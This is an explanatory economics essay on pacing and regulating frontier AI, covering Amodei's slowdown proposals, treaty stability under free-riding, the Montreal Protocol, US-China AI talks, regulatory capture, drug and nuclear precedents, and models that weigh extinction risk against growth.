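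In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model can develop its own successor without human involvement. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

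Anthropic acted on some of this by itself. It postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on the next one's capabilities. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, so it is a clearer case of voluntary restraint than the pauses earlier in the year. But Anthropic can reverse both decisions, and they don't bind its rivals.

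The promise about evaluators matters most for any later agreement, because evaluators could tell each company whether the others had slowed down. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. None of these promises appears to have led to a joint limit on pace.

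### Leakage and free-riding

Even if every American developer slowed down, other countries could undermine the effect in two ways. The first is leakage, in which a harmful activity moves to a country that doesn't restrict it. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tons, but its factories move abroad and emit 30 tons there, the leakage is 30%. The second is free-riding, in which a country benefits from others' restraint without slowing down itself, as shipowners can use a lighthouse they didn't help pay for.

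Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines which treaties can survive without a world government to enforce them. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

Suppose each unit of pollution that a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs that country q²/2. Acting alone, each country cuts 1 unit. If k countries sign a treaty and count the benefits to one another, each member cuts k units. With ten countries, a treaty among all ten gives each a net benefit of 50, compared with 9.5 without one. But a country that left would get 81.5, because the other nine would still cut 9 units each. Members gain by leaving until only three remain. Those three get 11.5 each, while the seven outsiders get 15.5 each.

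In this version of the model, a stable treaty never has more than three members, however many countries there are. Barrett found more generally that a treaty can keep many members only when it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it.

In the model, a treaty is more likely to hold when only two countries are involved. If one leaves, the treaty ends and both countries' payoffs fall from 2 to 1.5, so neither wants to leave. The United States and China might therefore keep an agreement that a hundred equal countries would abandon. However, the model leaves out the prize for winning the AI race, and that prize would give each country a reason to cheat that polluters don't have.

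### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country has since joined, and the world has phased out about 98% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

The United States stood to gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol whether or not other countries joined, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. According to estimates in Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had taken part, the same cuts would have been worth about $1.4 trillion to Americans. The costs were low partly because chemical companies such as DuPont could develop and sell substitutes.

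Other countries had less to gain, so the Montreal Protocol gave them reasons to join. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members and restricted imports of products that contained them. A country that stayed out lost more of its markets as membership grew. Barrett argues that once enough countries had joined, the rest were better off joining too. The trade measures also reduced leakage, since a factory that moved to a non-member could not easily sell back to members. Richer countries paid many of the costs of poorer ones through a fund.

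The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, gave countries much less reason to take part. Sunstein cites estimates that it would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and the treaty had no trade measures to discourage either decision. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets countries choose their own targets, and nearly all of them joined, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are about 60% higher than in 1990.

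An AI slowdown resembles the Montreal Protocol in that only a few countries matter. But CFC makers could sell a cheap substitute refrigerant, while a country that gives up the chance to be first in AI has no comparable alternative.

Restricting sales of advanced chips is the obvious trade measure, because few companies can make them. But a trade measure persuades a country to join a treaty only if joining brings relief from it. American limits on chip sales to China apply whatever China does about safety, so they may slow China down without giving it a reason to agree to anything. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the United States tightened these limits in November, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips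 it could still buy, because it was trying to develop its own. If it succeeds, the United States will have less to offer in a future deal.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

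The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Each side gives up little by agreeing to this, since neither wants a machine to start a war. The agreement would also be hard to verify, because outsiders can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or only approved the AI's.

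None of this slows development. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Disputes over chips and export controls also remain (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and tariffs are unresolved. Trump and Xi expect to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

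The dialogue could still make a later agreement easier. If American and Chinese researchers run the same tests and find the same dangerous behaviour, their estimates of the risk should move closer together. Honest warnings about incidents would build some of the trust that a pause requires. Verifying a slowdown would be much harder. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show whether operators are using the chips inside to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. They also can't detect improvements in algorithms, which don't require new buildings.

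China would also have to believe that it was joining a shared pause. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and exclude it from global governance. The suspicion isn't surprising, because Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with support for tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. An agreement that keeps China in second place is worth much less to it than the mutual pause in the table.

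### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Thezvi asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer matters because the stag hunt offers hope of an agreement only if each side prefers a shared pause to winning. Bessent similarly argues for staying ahead, calling America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

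The argument for racing assumes that a Chinese lead would be very harmful. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not by itself bring military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and much else.

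The more danger a second racer adds, the more harmful losing would have to be to justify racing. If each system has its own 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and China won't stop, the United States raises the total risk from 20% to 36% by racing too. With the other values from the table, racing is worthwhile only if losing to China would harm the United States by more than about 23, or roughly a quarter as much as the catastrophe would. Someone could reasonably believe this if they expect a Chinese victory to mean lasting domination, but not if they expect a few years of lost sales and influence. If the second racer added no risk, the United States would do better to race under either expectation.

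A slowdown may also shrink the American lead less than people assume, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this learning. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would go about six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Restraint in one country would then slow the other, which is the opposite of leakage.

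Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it. Each step up in capability requires several times as much computing power as the last. If each step takes ten times as much, a developer that gives up half its computing power falls behind by less than a third of a step.

These rough estimates suggest how long the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. If every American developer copied Anthropic's six-week delay and China kept its current pace, the delay would use up about a fifth of the lead of six to seven months. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would exceed that lead. Even if China could no longer follow American work, the lead would be 13 to 14 months, which is enough for a one-year slowdown, but a two-year slowdown would require China to slow down as well.

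## When would regulation cost more than the harm it prevents?

Even if China gained nothing from a one-year American slowdown, people would wait a year longer for any benefits from AI. Developers ignore many of those benefits when they make decisions, just as they ignore much of the harm. If the benefits they ignore are larger than the harms they ignore, an unregulated market develops AI too slowly, and a tax or a limit slows it further.

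In the first section's example, each unit cost 20 to make and did 30 of harm to outsiders. If each unit also gave outsiders 40 of benefit, its social cost would be only 10 and the best quantity would be 90. The untaxed market sells 80, which would leave society 50 worse off than at the best quantity. A government that noticed only the harm and taxed each unit at 30 would cut sales to 50 and raise that loss to 800.

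The benefits AI brings to people who don't pay for it don't excuse carelessness. If a company can prevent $20 of harm by spending $5, society gains $15 regardless of those benefits. The benefits are therefore a good argument against restricting AI as a whole, but a weak one against requiring developers to test and secure it.

### How little innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the gain from their innovations after the Second World War. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains how he reached this figure. If innovators kept most of the gain from higher productivity, profits would rise and prices would fall relatively little. Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture 7% of the gain in the first year, and that this extra profit then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy the innovations.

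An innovation worth 100 a year to society would therefore earn its inventor 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and less than 1 by the tenth. At a discount rate of 9%, the innovation is worth about 1,210 to society and 26 to the inventor, so the inventor receives 2.2% of its value. At a rate of 5%, the inventor's share would be 1.4%.

Econlib (2004) doubted that the 2.2% figure was firm, but didn't find a low number surprising, because corporate profits are only 10% to 15% of national income and much of that is an ordinary return on buildings and machines. The figure is also an average across very different industries. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large share of the gain, while weather forecasters keep hardly any.

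Much of the remaining 97.8% is consumer surplus, which isn't an externality, because customers chose the product. A competitive market can supply the right amount of an existing product no matter how much its customers gain from it. The inventor's small share matters earlier, when a company decides whether to spend billions developing a product that rivals will soon copy.

AI companies can still have too much reason to hurry. In the example, getting the innovation a month earlier is worth about 8 to society, but a company that beats its rival by a month may take the inventor's whole reward of 26. Its incentive to hurry is then about three times too strong. The incentive becomes too weak only if the rival is more than about three months behind.

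### What chatbots are worth to their users

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the 1,908 usable answers in March 2026, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 for the month. With 115 million users, that is a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion.

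The companies receive much less than their users gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned $14.2 billion in consumer revenue worldwide in 2025. Even if all of that came from Americans, users would have received about 92% of the combined total of user benefits and company revenue. Collis puts the share at 93% for 2024.

A small group of enthusiasts accounts for much of this value. The median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month. The 12% who refused even $500 contribute at least $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. The survey answers are also hypothetical.

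More importantly, few proposed rules would take chatbots away. If a rule delayed the next model by six months, users would lose only the added value of that model over the one they already had during the delay. The survey provides no evidence that this difference is large for ordinary users. Value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, and total value grew only because more people used AI. But new users may value AI less than earlier users did, which could hide some improvement. The survey also excludes spillovers such as faster scientific discovery, which could be the largest unpriced benefit.

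### Real regulators

The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that his colleagues compared real markets with ideal governments. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens this to a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other. Demsetz wanted economists to compare institutions that people could actually have, including their costs and mistakes.

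Demsetz was criticising Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that markets spend too little on invention and that governments should therefore pay for more of it. Demsetz's objection applies to both sides of the AI debate. Harm to outsiders doesn't prove that regulation would help, as Coase also argued, and Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate doesn't prove that governments should subsidise AI.

Officials may be too cautious because people blame them more for the harm they allow than for the benefits they delay. If a regulator approves an AI system that kills a patient, the family will know whom to accuse, but nobody may ever find out that another patient died because the regulator held back a system that would have saved her.

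Officials can also regulate the wrong thing. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the EU's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, was more than 100 pages long but never mentioned large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They also warn that a limit on model size could backfire, because there is growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to control and understand. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution about the work of Acemoglu and Lensman adds that a central regulator might push development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

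### Capture

George Stigler explained bad regulation by arguing, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), that industries usually acquire regulation and that it mainly serves them. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

An established company may prefer a rule that keeps rivals out over a cash subsidy, since newcomers would claim a share of the cash. Stigler's examples include the American airline regulator, which had not let any new major airline start since the regulator was created in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

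AI rules could protect large developers from smaller competitors. A $10 million audit equals 2% of a company's revenue if it takes in $500 million, but only 0.05% if it takes in $20 billion. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman observes that even rules that improve health or safety can have this effect. Large companies can afford the drug approval process more easily than small ones, and the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis led many small banks to close.

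Regulatory capture can also favour small companies. Stigler found that when the United States limited oil imports, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Small companies can have more influence in politics than in the market. The Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold favours them too.

Capture can also make rules too weak. A developer that wanted to avoid paying for harm to outsiders would lobby for small fines and for safety plans it could write itself, and the American laws already in force resemble such rules. Capture theory therefore gives as much reason to worry about lax regulation as about strict regulation. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that regulation is sometimes worse than the problem it addresses, but not that it always is.

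### New drugs after 1962

In 1962, Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective, not just safe. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the classic attempt to measure the harm this did. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, although his model based on the earlier years predicted no such fall. He valued the missing drugs by what patients would have paid for them, and found little sign that people had wasted much money on ineffective drugs before 1962. He concluded that the law hurt patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their drugs would have.

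The number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, also made companies and doctors in many countries more cautious. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that American regulation caused a substantial part, but not all, of the decline in the United States.

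FDA officials replied that the missing drugs were mostly minor variations and that the number of important advances had not fallen. Peltzman's valuation also relies on what people pay for a drug, which is a good guide to its value only if doctors can tell whether it works, and Congress had passed the law because it doubted that they could.

Peltzman studied a requirement to prove that products work. AI customers can often judge for themselves whether a model works, so his results are a strong argument against making developers prove that a model is useful. They are less relevant to making developers prove that it won't harm other people.

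### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, researchers studied dozens of types of nuclear reactor. Bryan and Teodoridis describe how American regulators began in 1962 to accept applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and wrote safety rules to suit them. The world's nuclear industry came to rely on light-water reactors, which even then were not considered the best design for safety or efficiency. An early AI rule that treated today's methods as the safe ones could likewise discourage researchers from finding better ones.

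American reactors became several times more expensive to build between the late 1960s and the 1980s, after inflation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that safety rules, which critics often blame, explained only part of the increase. Late design changes and less productive building sites also contributed. South Korea, which also regulates its reactors, cut costs while building similar designs repeatedly.

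Overpriced nuclear power can harm third parties because the alternative is often coal. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If excessive caution stopped one from being built and coal supplied the electricity instead, about 200 more people would die each year. Nuclear regulators protect the public from reactors, but they have little reason to count deaths from coal.

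### What is a lower risk of extinction worth?

The benefits of regulation could also be very large. Jones values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of extinction worth $100,000 per person, more than the average annual income of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income. Jones concludes that the United States could justify spending around 5% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, depending on how well the spending works.

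He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he admits that 4% may not have been the right amount. The comparison is stronger evidence of what people have accepted in an emergency than of what they should accept.

In his model, spending is worthwhile only if, approximately,

ξ × T × W > 1

Here T is the number of years before the danger arrives. W is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to eliminate the part of the risk that money can remove. ξ is the share of that removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and a life is worth 120 years of consumption by the time the danger arrives, so W is 0.01 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6. With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, the product ξTW is 3, so a large programme is worthwhile. If the risk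 were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

Jones ran the model with 10 million combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending on AI safety averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of cases. The least certain number is ξ, because no country has spent close to 5% of GDP on AI safety and observed the result. In the main case, the best level is 15.8%. It falls to 8.3% if a life is valued at $5 million instead of $10 million, and rises to 29.5% if one future generation is counted.

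### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, but if γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would make life only about a sixth better than it is now.

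| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because they directly offset the risk of extinction. Someone who might live 200 years instead of 100 has a lot to gain from accepting that risk, even if she cares little about money. But this assumes that the death rate halves, which is very optimistic. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, though he notes that many people would consider the first much worse.

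The table compares having AI now with never having it. Few people propose giving up AI forever, and Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. His figures therefore help in judging whether AI is worth having at all, but are little help in deciding whether a year's delay is worthwhile.

### Does waiting teach anything?

Joshua Gans, an innovation economist, argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) that regulators may learn about AI's harms mainly by watching people use it. Delaying adoption then postpones that learning as well as the benefits. His argument is stronger when people can stop using a system that turns out to be harmful.

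Suppose a system will be useful for 60 months and is worth $4 million a month to society. There is a 50% chance that it has a hidden fault that does $10 million of damage a month, and one month of use would reveal it. The government could release the system now, or wait six months for laboratory tests that would also reveal the fault. If it can withdraw a faulty system after the first month, immediate release is worth an expected $117 million and waiting is worth $108 million. If it can't withdraw the system, immediate release has an expected loss of $60 million, while waiting is still worth $108 million.

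Gans's argument is therefore persuasive for chatbots and office software, but not for a published model that anyone can copy or a system that might escape its developer's control. In those two cases, delaying release helps only if researchers can learn enough about the system beforehand. If laboratory tests revealed nothing, the government would face the same risk after a six-month delay.

Gans also argues, according to Bryan and Teodoridis, that a technology with known harms may still be the best one to develop. Its benefits are known too, whereas the alternative may prove just as dangerous and less useful. A penalty that drove companies away from the first technology could make the public worse off.

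### How much must a year's delay reduce the risk?

The cost of a delay depends on the benefits AI would have brought in that time. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. If these gains all came a year later, the total loss would be at most about 3.7% of one year's income. If AI instead raised growth from 2% to 10%, a year's delay would leave people about 8% poorer in every later year.

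The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worth its cost. It uses Jones's figures of $10 million for the value of a life and $56,000 for average yearly consumption, counts 40 years of life, and leaves out future generations.

| What AI would bring | Cost of a year's delay, in years of present consumption | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton's projection | 0.04 | 0.02 percentage points |
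| 10% growth, with γ at 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 points |
| 10% growth, with γ at 2, and half the death rate | 0.8, plus a 0.5-point higher risk of death | 0.9 points |
| 10% growth, with γ at 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 points |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000 should reject the delay in every row, because even removing the whole risk would gain only 0.01 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 5%, and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, expects a gain of 0.5 points, which justifies the delay in the first two rows but not the last two. If the same person thinks the rule has only a 50% chance of working, the expected gain falls to 0.25 points and justifies the delay only in the first row.

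Jones observes that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Combining the smallest benefits with the largest dangers is therefore inconsistent unless the reason is explained. Someone who expects AI to be only modestly useful has less reason to fear extinction, and someone who expects it to cure most diseases has to count the patients who would die during a delay.

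Safeguards that don't delay AI can be worthwhile even if they reduce risk by much less. Stronger security that cost 0.1% of a year's consumption, or $56 a person, would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 1 in 180,000.
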